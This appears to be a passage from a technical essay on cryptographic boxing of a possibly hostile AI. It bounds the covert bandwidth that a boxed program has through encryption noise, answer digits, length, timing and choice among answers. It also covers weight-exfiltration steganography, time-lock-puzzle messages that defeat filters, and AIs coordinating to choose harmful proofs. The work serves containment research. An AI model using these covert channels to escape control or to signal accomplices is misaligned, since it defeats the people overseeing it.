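Write h for everything the program did that could affect the noise, P_h for the distribution of the sanitized noise after history h, and p_h for the probability that the program chooses h. Let P be the average of all the P_h. The mutual information I measures how much the noise tells the key holder about h, on average. *Entropy production in communication channels* (2023) writes it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, introduced earlier for CKKS:

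I = Σ p_h · D(P_h‖P).

The average P depends on the program's strategy, which we don't know. We can replace it with any fixed distribution Q by writing ln(P_h/Q) as ln(P_h/P) + ln(P/Q) and taking the average:

Σ p_h · D(P_h‖Q) = I + D(P‖Q).

*Binary Deletion Channel Capacity to Within One Hundredth of a Bit* (2026) uses this split to separate the information in a channel from the error due to the choice of Q. The last term is never negative, so I is at most the left-hand side. So if every history gives a distribution within divergence ρ of Q, the program can send at most ρ nats per ciphertext, whatever its strategy. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.

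Suppose a sender can choose between the fair coin and the bent coin from earlier, which lands heads with probability 0.6, and the receiver sees one toss. We take Q to be a coin that lands heads with probability 0.55. Both coins are within 0.0051 nats of Q, so a toss carries at most 0.0073 bits, although the statistical distance between the coins is 0.1. The sender needs at least 136 tosses to send one bit reliably.

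The bound is tight for the best choice of Q. According to a theorem in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012), the capacity of a channel with finitely many outputs equals the smallest ρ that any Q can achieve.

For Gaussian flooding, let the old noise in each of n coefficients be between −B and B, and let the fresh noise have standard deviation σ. We take Q to be the fresh noise alone. As for CKKS, a shift of e gives a divergence of e²/(2σ²), which Li and colleagues note is also exact for Gaussians restricted to whole numbers. The coefficients' divergences add up, so

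ρ = nB²/(2σ²).

With n = 2¹⁵ and σ = 2²⁰·B, this bound is 2¹⁵/2⁴¹ = 2⁻²⁶ nats, or about 0.00000002 bits. The program would need at least 46 million ciphertexts to send a single bit reliably. If B were a thousand times too small, the bound would rise a millionfold, to about 0.02 bits.

When σ is close to B, a wider Q gives a better bound. If Q is a Gaussian with variance σ² + B², the bound is ½·log₂(1 + B²/σ²) bits per coefficient, which is Shannon's formula for a channel with Gaussian noise. For larger σ, the two bounds are nearly equal.

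The same argument works for uniform flooding, even though the Rényi divergence was infinite there. We can take Q to be uniform from −B′ − B to B′ + B, which covers every shifted interval. The divergence from Q is then less than B/B′ for each coefficient, so the program can send less than nB/B′ nats per ciphertext.

The table shows these bounds for 32,768 coefficients. The last column gives the statistical distance between the two histories that are easiest to tell apart.

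| Fresh noise | Most the program can send per ciphertext | Distance between two histories |
|---|---|---|
| None, 20-bit old noise | 655,360 bits | Up to 1 |
| Gaussian, σ = B | 16,384 bits | Almost 1 |
| Gaussian, σ = 2⁸·B | 0.36 bits | 0.52 |
| Uniform, B′ = 2²⁰·B | 0.045 bits | 0.03 |
| Gaussian, σ = 2²⁰·B | 0.00000002 bits | 0.00014 |
| Gaussian, σ = 2⁸⁷·B | Less than 2⁻¹⁵⁹ bits | About 2⁻⁸⁰ |

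Gaussian noise limits the information much better than uniform noise of a similar size. With uniform noise, a total near the end of the range can rule out some histories, while with Gaussian noise even an extreme total only makes some histories a little more likely than others.

All these bounds assume that the evaluator also makes the *a* part of the ciphertext uniform, so that it carries no information. If that step relies on ring-LWE, the bounds hold only against a key holder who can't solve ring-LWE.

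### A bound from statistical distance

The washing machine and Kluczniak's sanitizer come with a bound on statistical distance instead of a divergence. If any two histories lead to ciphertexts within distance δ of each other, and a ciphertext is L bits long, the program can send at most

δ·L + H(δ)

bits, where H(δ) = −δ·log₂δ − (1 − δ)·log₂(1 − δ). This follows from a standard limit on how much the entropies of two nearby distributions can differ.

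The factor L accounts for a sanitizer that almost always works but occasionally does nothing. If it fails with probability δ, and a failure exposes all L bits the ciphertext can hold, the average leak is about δ·L bits.

An LWE ciphertext of 1,025 32-bit numbers is L = 32,800 bits long. For δ = 2⁻⁸⁰, the bound on the leak is about 2⁻⁶⁵ bits per ciphertext, or 2⁻⁵² bits for the answer of 8,000 ciphertexts. Even at Kluczniak's limit of 30 bits for rings of this size (δ = 2⁻³⁰), the answer would leak at most 0.24 bits.

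Even when the average leak is small, there can be a small chance of a large one, so it's useful to also bound the key holder's chance of success. *A Cryptographic Treatment of the Wiretap Channel* (2012) studies messages that reach an eavesdropper through a noisy channel. It proves that seeing the channel's output improves the eavesdropper's chance of guessing any property of the message by at most δ, the largest distance between the outputs for any two messages.

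With Gaussian flooding at σ = 2²⁰·B, seeing the noise adds at most about 1 in 7,000 to the key holder's chance of guessing the boxed program's message correctly. This limit holds for any message, whether it is a single bit, a password or the first line of the AI's code.

### How much flooding is enough?

Limiting the number of bits takes much less noise than making histories indistinguishable. For 32,768 coefficients, σ = 154·B is enough to limit the program to one bit per ciphertext. Each further doubling of σ divides this limit by four but only halves the statistical distance. Reducing that distance to 2⁻⁸⁰ takes σ = 2⁸⁷·B.

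This greatly affects the size of the modulus. Suppose the old noise is below B = 2²⁰, the messages are single bits, and we leave room for ten standard deviations of fresh noise. The modulus then needs 46 bits for σ = 2²⁰·B and 113 bits for σ = 2⁸⁷·B.

This doesn't contradict Kluczniak and Santato's lower bound on the noise for circuit privacy in CKKS. Their formula gives exactly σ = 2²⁰·B for this ring with λ = 19, and 19 bits of security is too low for a secret circuit. But they require the attacker's advantage to be negligible, while a limit on bandwidth tolerates a small advantage as long as the program can't accumulate many of them.

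A similar saving is possible with the washing machine. In the FHEW estimate, the fresh noise in each round is 2⁸ times larger than the old noise, so one round limits each ciphertext to 2⁻⁸ nats, or 45 bits for 8,000 ciphertexts. After that round, the noise distributions for all histories share a fraction 1 − 2⁻⁸ of their probability, and this shared part carries no information. A second round lets through at most 2⁻⁸ nats from the remaining fraction of 2⁻⁸, which lowers the limit to 2⁻¹⁶ nats per ciphertext. Two rounds therefore limit the whole answer to 0.18 bits, apart from a negligible contribution from failed bootstrappings, whereas reaching a distance of 2⁻⁸⁰ takes ten rounds.

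The weaker aim seems acceptable if the main worry is a long message, such as a copy of the AI's weights or working code for an attack, and the box releases a small, fixed number of ciphertexts. The builder can then choose a total limit, such as a thousandth of a bit, and divide it among the ciphertexts.

It is not acceptable in every case.

- A single bit may be enough to do harm, for example if it tells an accomplice whether to act. At σ = 2⁸·B the program can send only 0.36 bits on average, but the key holder can still tell the two easiest histories apart 76 percent of the time.
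- A service that runs the box millions of times gives the program many chances to repeat the same message. The limit then has to cover all the runs together.
- The noise may also protect the secret key, as in CKKS or threshold decryption. There an attacker can collect small hints from many decryptions and combine them, so the key holders need the full amount.

If the parameters already leave room for full flooding, as they often do in BFV and BGV, there is little reason to add less noise.

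### When the sender controls the randomness

Researchers have reported much higher rates for hiding data in ciphertexts, but under different conditions. In *Anamorphic Encryption*, Persiano, Phan and Yung (2022) consider a government that can demand the receiver's secret key and dictate what the sender writes. They show that the sender can still hide a second message in an ordinary-looking ciphertext, for a reader with an additional key.

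Catalano, Giunta and Migliaro prove in *Limits of Black-Box Anamorphic Encryption* that a method that treats the encryption scheme as a black box can hide only on the order of log λ bits per ciphertext. A sender using such a method can't meaningfully alter a ciphertext and can only choose among those the scheme produces. A choice among k ciphertexts conveys at most log₂ k bits, so hiding 20 bits takes about a million encryptions.

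Methods designed for a particular scheme can avoid this limit. *Randomness-Recovery Trapdoors* (Do, Persiano and colleagues, 2026) describes how to hide the message in the random numbers of two lattice schemes, using keys generated for the purpose. In *Anamorphism Beyond One-To-One Messaging* (Do, Persiano and colleagues, 2025), one lattice ciphertext carries different hidden messages for several groups of readers. *Covert Federated Learning under Regulation based on Threshold Anamorphic Encryption* (Xu, Wang and He, 2026) applies the idea to Kyber, the scheme behind a US encryption standard. The hidden message can be read only when all the participants work together.

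A server can also hide data in a ciphertext that someone else has encrypted. In *Reversible Data hiding in Encrypted Domain with Public Key Embedding Mechanism* (2022), Ke, Zhang and colleagues embed one to three bits for every encrypted bit in LWE ciphertexts with dimensions from 240 to 820. The holder of the secret key can still decrypt the original message correctly and read the extra bits. The researchers found no decryption errors in a million bits. The rate depends on how much room the noise leaves below the decryption threshold, and each additional hidden bit halves the noise that the scheme can tolerate. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Encapsulated Difference Expansion for Reversible Data hiding* (2019) proposes a related method based on key switching, an operation that replaces an enlarged ciphertext with a shorter one that encrypts the same message.

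A boxed program chooses its working values, which are the messages, but someone else chooses the random numbers and handles the ciphertexts. In contrast, the sender in anamorphic encryption influences the random numbers, though it may have no say over the message, and Ke and colleagues' server can change the ciphertext directly. Persiano and colleagues point out that a sender can't hide anything if someone else dictates both the message and the randomness. The program has some room to hide information because it controls the messages, but it can't use any of these methods. A dishonest evaluator could use them, and would get much closer to the ceiling of 80 kilobytes.

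Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much a boxed program can send through the noise. The closest experiment is Li and colleagues' attack on PALISADE, in which two pairs of inputs with the same exact answer gave published errors that differed by a factor of about 55. But they chose the inputs to a short formula directly, whereas a boxed program would have to act through an interpreter and many bootstrappings. A direct test would run the same interpreter on programs that give the same answer but use different working values, then compare the noise using the secret key. Without such a test, it isn't safe to assume that the raw channel is narrow.

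## How many bits could it put into the answer itself?

Two rounds of washing limit what the noise can carry to about 0.18 bits across an answer of 8,000 one-bit ciphertexts. But the program also writes the 8,000 message bits that those ciphertexts encrypt. Sanitization has to preserve the message, so anything the program hides in it comes through unchanged.

Suppose a boxed program returns 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each, and the recipient needs only the first 8 bits of each. The program can set the other 24 bits to anything without making any number noticeably wrong. That leaves 24,000 bits for hidden data, enough for 3,000 characters of plain text, or about 500 words.

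Hiding a message in innocent-looking data is called steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives the example of a picture that carries a message in the least significant bits of its pixels and looks unchanged. Text can also carry hidden messages, and the best methods can hide almost as many bits in a language model's reply as the reply's entropy, which measures how much random choice went into its wording.

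Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who has taken over a company's AI server and wants to smuggle out the model's weights in ordinary replies. Their defence reruns the model on a trusted machine with the same random seed and checks that it produces the same words. For a model with 30 billion parameters, this cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5 percent of what was possible without the check. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of one.

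This defence detects only departures from the model's normal behaviour. If a boxed program hides messages by design, running it again reproduces them. The builder of a box therefore has to limit what the answer can contain.

### Chosen digits and errors

In an exact scheme, the program chooses every digit of the answer. In CKKS, the last digits also contain noise.

Suppose the scaling factor Δ is 1,000,000 and the recipient needs only the 3.14 in the answer. The program writes 3.140300 to send the number 3. If the noise is −4, the recipient reads 3.140296. The program chose the digits 0300 exactly but did not choose the noise, although its working values may have influenced the noise's size.

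The program can allow for the error by using only multiples of 100 in the last four digits. Any reading from 0251 to 0349 then means 3. This leaves 100 possible values, or 6.6 bits per number, as long as the noise stays below 50.

A key holder can add noise to CKKS answers to protect the secret key, but this does not stop the program from putting bits into the answer, because digits it writes above the noise remain readable. Not everyone adds this noise. For example, *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) runs its demonstrations in OpenFHE's default mode and claims no IND-CPA-D security for them.

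### Rounding or adding noise

The evaluator can remove the free digits while the answer is still encrypted. If each bit has its own ciphertext, it withholds the ciphertexts of the 24 low bits. If a TFHE ciphertext holds several bits, one programmable bootstrapping can replace each value with its rounded version. Rounding is harder in CKKS because the evaluator can only add and multiply, so it has to approximate the jumps in the rounding function with a polynomial. The results are only close to the rounded values, so the decryption device has to round them again.

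The alternative is to add enough noise to drown the free digits. Call the smallest difference that matters to the recipient a step. The free digits then let the program move each number within a range of one step. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of σ steps, the program can hide at most

log₂(1 + 1/(4.13·σ))

bits in each number. For large σ, Shannon's formula gives a lower limit, ½·log₂(1 + 1/(4σ²)). The table applies these two standard bounds to the 1,000 numbers. Its figures are original calculations.

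| Treatment | Typical error, in steps | Most the free digits can carry per number | In 1,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 bits | 24,000 bits |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.7 bits | 4,700 bits |
| Noise, σ = 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.88 bits | 880 bits |
| Noise, σ = 4 | 4 | 0.011 bits | 11 bits |
| Rounding to the nearest step | 0.29 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Rounding is clearly better than adding noise here. Noise that damages the answer as much as rounding does can leave 880 hidden bits, and noise strong enough to reduce them to 11 makes about three of the eight useful bits unreliable.

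In CKKS, the noise still determines which way values near a rounding boundary round. A program that could set all 1,000 numbers to such values might release up to 1,000 bits of information about the noise. Exact arithmetic avoids this because the value has no noise when the evaluator rounds it.

If the check tolerates small errors, the program can again hide information in the answer. Suppose the check accepts any number within 0.01 steps of the correct value. If the correct value is 2.495, the program may submit 2.49 or 2.503, which round to 2 and 3. About 2 percent of numbers lie this close to a boundary, so the program can choose the rounded result for about 20 of the 1,000 and hide about 20 bits. To remove this choice, the check has to require one exact result for every number.

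Rounding also leaves the 8,000 useful bits in place, so the program can still write a message in them unless the check determines what they must be.

### A fixed length

An answer's length can carry information even if its content is harmless. A program that can stop at any of 1,000 lengths can send about 10 bits through the length alone. Gentry's fixed circuit prevents this by always producing the same number of output bits. The evaluator also has to set the unused positions to zero, or the program could hide information in the padding.

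The timing of the answer needs the same treatment. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010), a sequel to the box proposal, a filter accepts the AI's answer only during the first ten minutes and always reports at exactly ten minutes.

If length and timing are fixed, an n-bit answer can carry at most n bits of information, regardless of how the program works or how weak the check is. Some tasks need very few bits. For example, the system in *HE-OFT* decrypts only one index and one label. If there were 1,000 possible indices and 10 possible labels, there would be 10,000 possible outputs, or 13.3 bits.

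### Choosing among correct answers

A check can lower the limit further by accepting only correct answers. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, the safe case is a problem with a unique answer that the box can verify. If several answers are correct, the AI can influence the reader by choosing among them.

A choice among k acceptable answers carries at most log₂ k bits. The program can also fail to answer, which raises the limit to log₂(k + 1) bits, so it can convey up to one bit even when only one answer is acceptable.

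The number of acceptable answers is often much larger than it seems. If a program may return a list of 100 different items in any order, it can hide about 525 bits in its choice among the 100! possible orders. The evaluator can remove all of these bits by sorting the list under encryption. A mathematical proof or a piece of software is harder to standardize, because its author can change names, reorder steps and add detours without making it wrong. Christiano warned that a valid proof might also encode a threat.

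In the sequel, he tried to take this choice away from the AI. A filter checks each proposed proof but reports only whether it is valid, and a new AI answers each question.

1. The questioner finds the shortest length at which an AI can produce a proof, by trying different lengths.
2. The questioner then adds random constraints, each of which about half of all possible proofs satisfy. If there are 1,000 proofs, about ten constraints leave one.
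3. The filter releases a proof that meets all the constraints.

A binary search keeps the number of questions small. For a proof a trillion bits long, Christiano estimated about 80.

The filter can verify a "yes" but not a "no", so if the AIs pretend they can't satisfy more than a few constraints, the questioner stops too early and the last AI can choose among many proofs. Christiano hoped to prevent this by rewarding each AI for a valid proof and punishing it for failing to give one. Commenters objected that the AIs might coordinate without communicating, by predicting what the others would do. For example, they could all settle on the first proof that contains a particular harmful message. Christiano later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all", though he thought the earlier article on boxing had held up well.

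Removing the AI's choice of answer would not make every answer safe either. Christiano gave the example that if almost all cures for cancer also wiped out humanity, a randomly selected cure would be as dangerous as one the AI had picked.

### How few bits are safe?

Researchers have also studied short answers without encryption, for AIs that can only answer questions, which they call oracles. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that such an AI is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape, and that at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead someone to release it.

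Their low-bandwidth oracle can only pick an answer from a list its designers believe is safe. For more general questions, the designers estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. In the extreme case, the oracle answers one question with yes or no. *Contest*, the announcement of a $1,000 prize for good questions to put to oracles, acknowledges that this design prevents users from asking whatever they like or discussing what a question means.

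Safe answers may become dangerous in combination. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the two oracles might each supply half of a dangerous message. The designers can avoid this only by verifying the first half and settling the first oracle's reward before they ask for the second. The same problem arises when someone runs a box repeatedly, because 100 answers of 5 bits each add up to 500 bits.

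Nobody knows how long the shortest dangerous message is. In an online discussion of a later proposal for a cryptographic box, one reader suggested that 2¹⁶ bits might be too few to persuade a person to release the AI, but wasn't sure. The box's designer replied that 2¹⁶ bits is 8,192 characters of text, which seemed more than enough to persuade someone. The designer expected even 256 bits to be too many to be safe if people examined them closely, and preferred to decrypt nothing and use the box only as a precaution in case someone ran a superintelligence anyway.

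These are guesses, but the lower figure is not absurd. A 256-bit message is only 32 characters long, which is very short for an argument, but it can hold a common type of encryption key. An accomplice who already had an encrypted file might need only that key to read it. The safe number of bits therefore depends on what the recipients already have and how easy they are to persuade.

### Can a check catch hidden messages?

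A check could also try to recognize and reject harmful answers without limiting their length. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that no efficient filter can do this for every AI, given a standard type of cryptographic assumption. For any language model whose output is random enough, they construct a second model whose replies contain harmful messages, but which no efficient filter can tell apart from the first model's replies, even if the filter runs longer than the model.

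The construction uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set but slow to solve. In the version by Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. Whoever sets the puzzle knows the prime factors of n and can use them to compute the result quickly.

For example, let n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. Squaring 2 ten times modulo 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The setter knows that 77 = 7·11, and can therefore replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder modulo 6·10 = 60, which is 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16. When n and t are large, the solver has to do a very long calculation that nobody knows how to split among several computers, while the setter still needs only a moment.

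The malicious model encrypts its message with the puzzle's solution as the key. A language model normally uses random numbers to pick its words, but this one uses the puzzle and the encrypted message instead. If it would write "big" or "large" with equal probability, its choice can encode one bit. The puzzle looks random to anyone who can't solve it, so the reply looks ordinary. A reader with enough time can recover the puzzle from the words, solve it and decrypt the message.

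Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) also tested two existing filters, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma, in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. They sent 1,097 prompts designed to get around safety measures to three models that others had modified to answer harmful questions. Each filter let through between 59 and 90 percent of the replies to prompts it had passed. Those figures include any harmless replies, and both filters are small models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the best filters available now. The theorem matters more for a box because it concerns a model that deliberately hides its messages.

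An encrypted check computes the same yes or no as an unencrypted one, so the theorem applies to it too. The builder of a box can't rely on a general check to certify that a long text is harmless.

But the theorem does not rule out every useful check. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that filtering is trivial when it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful. Their result also requires answers that involve a lot of random choice, so it does not apply to problems with a unique answer. When n is 2,048 bits long, the puzzle alone takes up about 4,000 bits, too many for a short answer, although an accomplice with a prearranged code could manage with far fewer. Limits on length and precision still work, because they don't depend on recognizing the hidden message.

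Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter needs computing power comparable to the model's own, as well as access to its internals. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a check can easily verify the factors of a large number even when finding them took an enormous computation. For free-form answers, though, a box could give the check access to the model's internals, because the evaluator already holds the AI's code and working memory as ciphertexts and the check could take them as further inputs. The theorem does not rule out such a check, but nobody knows how to write one that would reliably find a hidden message in a superintelligent program's memory.

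## What if keys, ciphertexts or the sanitizer are dishonest?

The limits on what a boxed program can send through the noise come from theorems about sanitization. These theorems allow the program to be hostile, but they assume that everything around it works as it should:

- Whoever generated the keys followed the rules.
- The ciphertexts that go into the computation are valid encryptions.
- Decryption practically never returns a wrong message.
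- The sanitizer's random numbers are truly random, and the key holder doesn't know them.

In a cloud service, the customer supplies the keys and the input ciphertexts, so a server with a secret program has to expect that either could be forged. In Christiano's box, the builder supplies both. The evaluator is the bigger worry there, because it produces the final ciphertexts and would normally sanitize them too.

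### A public key with a hidden pattern

Sanitizers use the encryptions of zero in the public key to make the *a* part of a ciphertext uniform. A dishonest key holder can choose these encryptions so that the *a* part does not become uniform.

Suppose every encryption of zero in the toy scheme has an *a* part whose second entry is five times the first, plus an error of at most 1. Two earlier ciphertexts of the message 1 had the *a* parts (39, 31) and (27, 60). Subtracting five times the first entry from the second, modulo 64, gives 28 and 53. If the evaluator adds an encryption of zero with *a* = (7, 36), these numbers become 29 and 54. The key holder can still tell the two ciphertexts apart, however much noise the evaluator adds to the *b* part.

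The evaluator can't find such a pattern by inspecting a realistic key. If the last entry of each vector is a secret combination of the others plus a small error, the vectors are LWE samples, which look random to anyone who doesn't know the combination.

### Malicious circuit privacy

Ostrovsky, Paskin-Cherniavsky and Paskin-Cherniavsky, in *Maliciously Circuit-Private FHE* (2014), constructed the first FHE scheme that hides the evaluator's circuit even from a client who forges both the key and the ciphertext. Their definition requires a simulator Sim such that for every public key pk* and ciphertext c*, however malformed, there is an input x* with

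Sim(C(x*)) ≈ Eval(pk*, C, c*) for every circuit C.

A forged ciphertext then works like an encryption of some input x*, and the client learns only C(x*), which it could have learned by encrypting x* honestly. The input x* must be the same for every secret circuit C. If x* could depend on C, the result might reveal more about C than an honest query would.

The simulator may take unlimited time, because earlier results rule out efficient simulation for general two-message protocols without shared setup. In return, the guarantee is statistical.

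The task is much easier if the client and the evaluator have a common reference string, a public string that neither of them chose. The client can then attach a non-interactive zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the key and the ciphertext are valid without revealing anything else. The evaluator refuses to compute if the proof is invalid.

But such a proof shows only that honest key generation could have produced the key, not that the client drew it at random. The key with the hidden pattern would pass, since honest key generation can produce any vector *a*. The sanitizer therefore has to work for every valid key, not just almost all. The evaluator can rule out this particular pattern by requiring the client to compute the vectors *a* from the common reference string.

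Ostrovsky and colleagues also require that decryption never fail. Otherwise, a client might search for a valid key and ciphertext that give a wrong answer for some circuits, and so learn something about the circuit that no input x* would reveal. Designers can prevent decryption failures by cutting off the tails of the noise distribution.

Without a common reference string, the evaluator has to check the client's key and ciphertext under encryption. In Ostrovsky and colleagues' scheme, the client encrypts and sends the random numbers it used and every intermediate value from its key generation and encryption. The evaluator can then check all the steps in parallel with a shallow circuit, which can be evaluated using a simpler encryption scheme that already resists forgeries. If the check fails, the output doesn't depend on the evaluator's secret circuit.

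This check is slow because it has to work through the inner details of the FHE scheme. *Maliciously Circuit-Private FHE from Information-Theoretic Principles* (Döttling and Dujmovic, 2022) avoids the check by limiting how much information a ciphertext can hold. Suppose the client sends an encrypted bit that selects one of two values, and should learn nothing about the other value.

1. The evaluator picks two random strings of, say, 1,000 bits each, and uses the client's bit to select one of them under encryption.
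2. It compresses the resulting ciphertext to about 1,100 bits. Some recent schemes can do this, because their compressed ciphertexts are hardly longer than the message.
3. It masks each value with a key derived from one of the strings, and removes the mask of the selected value under encryption.

Whatever the client sent, 1,100 bits can't determine all 2,000 random bits in the two strings, so at least one string remains largely unknown and keeps its value hidden. Which string stays hidden may depend on the strings themselves. The proof must handle this case, which was missing from an earlier argument of this kind.

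Garbled circuits extend the method from a choice between two values to any shallow circuit. The evaluator cuts a deeper circuit into shallow slices and masks the values that pass between them. The output is an ordinary ciphertext, so another evaluator can continue the computation and still hide its own circuit, even if the previous evaluator was malicious. The client learns the circuit's depth and the size of its intermediate results, which Ostrovsky and colleagues' scheme hides. This leak wouldn't matter in a box, since the interpreter is public.

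### Proving the key once

Ducas and Stehlé pointed out that an evaluator who knows the key is honest can easily deal with forged ciphertexts by bootstrapping each input ciphertext once before using it. Any list of numbers of the right length has some phase, and bootstrapping turns the list into a valid encryption of some message with noise of the normal size. In the toy scheme, a forger might send a ciphertext with phase 24, halfway between the marks for 1 and 2. Bootstrapping turns it into a normal encryption of either 1 or 2, and always the same one.

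A single proof about the key is then enough for any number of ciphertexts. But the proof has to cover the whole key, and Ducas and Stehlé called the statement to be proved gigantic, since public keys could take up several gigabytes. Hwang's 2025 work on sanitizing TFHE ciphertexts includes a concrete zero-knowledge proof that a TFHE public key is well formed, which he believes is the first.

A client can also prove that each ciphertext is valid, which is useful in schemes that avoid bootstrapping. A post on Zama's forum, *Proving BFV input-ciphertext validity in Noir/UltraHonk (ZKPoK for fhEVM-style inputs)*, describes a proof that the message, the errors and the sender's random polynomial are all within their permitted ranges. For ring degree 1,024, the proof takes about 0.9 seconds to produce, but nobody has audited the method. Zama's TFHE-rs library includes a production version of such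 a proof for its own ciphertexts. These proofs limit the errors, but a sender can still choose the worst errors within the limit, so an evaluator that uses noise flooding has to use the worst-case bound.

### How a reaction can reveal the key

A dishonest evaluator can return a ciphertext that doesn't come from the computation, and its decryption may depend on the secret key. In TFHE, every entry of the key is 0 or 1. The toy ciphertext ((16, 0, …, 0), 16) has phase 16 if the first entry is 0 and phase 0 if it is 1, so it decrypts to 1 or 0 respectively.

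The evaluator can learn the entry without seeing the result if the key holder accepts one answer but finds the other meaningless and asks for a new computation. Recovering a key with 810 entries, as in Kluczniak's parameters, would take 810 such reactions. Fauzi, Hovd and Raddum (2022), in *On the IND-CCA1 Security of FHE Schemes*, argue that this threat is realistic because a client who gets a useless result will naturally ask for the computation again.

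Cryptographers model this threat by letting the attacker request decryptions of any ciphertexts. In the stronger version, IND-CCA2, the attacker can keep making requests after receiving the target ciphertext, but can't submit the target itself. No homomorphic scheme can be IND-CCA2 secure, because the attacker can add an encryption of zero to the target, which gives a different ciphertext with the same message, and request its decryption.

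In the weaker version, IND-CCA1, the attacker must stop requesting decryptions before receiving the target ciphertext. A homomorphic scheme can in principle be secure in this sense, but not if it publishes a bootstrapping key, because that key contains the secret key in encrypted form and the attacker can ask for its decryption. Fauzi and colleagues also reviewed the known schemes without bootstrapping and found that an attacker who can request decryptions can recover the secret key in every one. Secure general constructions exist in theory, but by 2022 nobody had turned one into a concrete scheme.

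A box could fail this way in a single run. A dishonest evaluator could take the encrypted key entries from the bootstrapping key, present them as the AI's answer and attach an encryption of 1 as the check bit. The 810 entries would fit in an 8,000-bit answer. If the key holder decrypted and published that answer, anyone with copies of the evaluator's files could decrypt the AI.

### When an exact scheme decrypts wrongly

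Honestly generated ciphertexts can also be dangerous if decryption sometimes fails, because IND-CPA security then no longer guarantees IND-CPA-D security, even for an exact scheme. Two attacks published in 2024 showed that this problem affected popular software.

In *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes*, Cheon, Choe and colleagues broke the default BFV implementation in OpenFHE by repeatedly adding a ciphertext to itself. The toy encryption of zero ((22, 7), 3) has noise 1, and the gap between messages is 16. Doubling the ciphertext four times multiplies its noise by 16, so the result decrypts to 1 instead of 0. This wrong answer equals the original noise, which an attacker can use to compute the key, as in CKKS.

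In the actual attack the gap was about 2⁴⁴, so 44 doublings were enough. As in the attack on CKKS with 10,000 copies of one ciphertext, the library's noise estimate assumed independent errors. On that assumption, the probability of a wrong answer would have been about one in 2 to the power of 190 million.

Their attack on TFHE uses the rounding step at the start of bootstrapping. Everyone can see the rounding error in each entry of the ciphertext, but only the errors at positions where the key is 1 affect the phase. When these errors add up to a large positive number, decryption fails. So if an attacker averages the rounding errors at each position over many failures, the average is clearly positive where the key is 1 and close to zero where it is 0.

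In a simulation with the default parameters of TFHE-rs at the time, 256 failures revealed the whole key. But only about one in 2⁴⁰ bootstrappings failed, so one processor thread would need around 300 years to produce a single failure and roughly 77,000 years to produce all 256. Cheon and colleagues also carried out the attack through the library's normal interface, but they first changed the parameters so that about 1 percent of bootstrappings failed.

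In *On the practical CPAD security of "exact" and threshold FHE schemes*, Checri, Sirdey and colleagues enlarged the noise in small steps until decryption first failed, which revealed its original size. They recovered full keys from BFV and BGV implementations in SEAL and OpenFHE, from BFV in Lattigo and from an older TFHE library, usually in about an hour or less. The attack failed against HElib because that library tracks an upper bound on the noise and does not decrypt when the bound gets too high.

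Both attacks need someone who chooses the computation and learns the decrypted results. That person could learn them as a member of a group that decrypts together, or by watching a client whose behaviour shows when an answer was wrong. A boxed program can't choose which ciphertexts the interpreter adds, so it can't carry out these attacks by itself, but an evaluator working with the recipient could.

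The remedy is to make failures too rare to be observed, as Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025) confirm for failures in bootstrapping. Checri and colleagues found that reducing TFHE's failure probability from 2⁻⁸⁰ to 2⁻¹²⁸, the level in Zama's example parameters, increased bootstrapping time from 40 to 60 milliseconds. In BFV, they found that tracking the noise and blocking unsafe decryptions made multiplications 35 percent slower for circuits with four levels of multiplication, and almost four times slower in the worst case they tested.

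### When the client returns only ciphertexts

Some protocols avoid bootstrapping on the server by having the client refresh ciphertexts. The server sends a noisy ciphertext, and the client decrypts it, encrypts the message again and sends back the new ciphertext. *On the Privacy of Protocols based on CPA-Secure Homomorphic Encryption* (Akavia and Vald, 2021) describes an attack that recovers the client's input in a wide family of such protocols, even when the scheme is exact and the attacker sees only encrypted data.

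An artificial example shows how an IND-CPA-secure scheme can fail to protect the secret key from a malicious server. A secure scheme is modified so that encryption outputs the message openly if the message is the secret key. This doesn't help an attacker in the IND-CPA game, who would already have to know the key to submit it. But a malicious server can take the encrypted key from the evaluation key, send it to the client and ask for a fresh encryption. When the client decrypts it and encrypts the result, it publishes its secret key.

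Akavia, Gentry and colleagues, in *Achievable CCA2 Relaxation for Homomorphic Encryption*, defined a security notion called funcCPA for this setting and proved that it is sufficient. The attacker can submit a ciphertext c and a function f, and receives

Enc(f(Dec(c))),

a new encryption of the result, as Dodis, Halevi and Wichs (2023), in *Security with Functional Re-Encryption from CPA*, put it. This gives the attacker more than IND-CPA does, but less than a decryption.

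Sanitization provides this security, here by protecting the client. If the client sanitizes every ciphertext it returns, its reply gives the server practically nothing new. The server could have produced almost the same reply alone by evaluating f on c and sanitizing the result, since both ciphertexts contain the same message. Akavia and Vald prove that any scheme with a sanitization algorithm, such as BGV or FHEW, can protect these protocols against malicious servers.

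### The sanitizer's random numbers

Sanitization has to be random, which creates an opening for whoever picks the random numbers.

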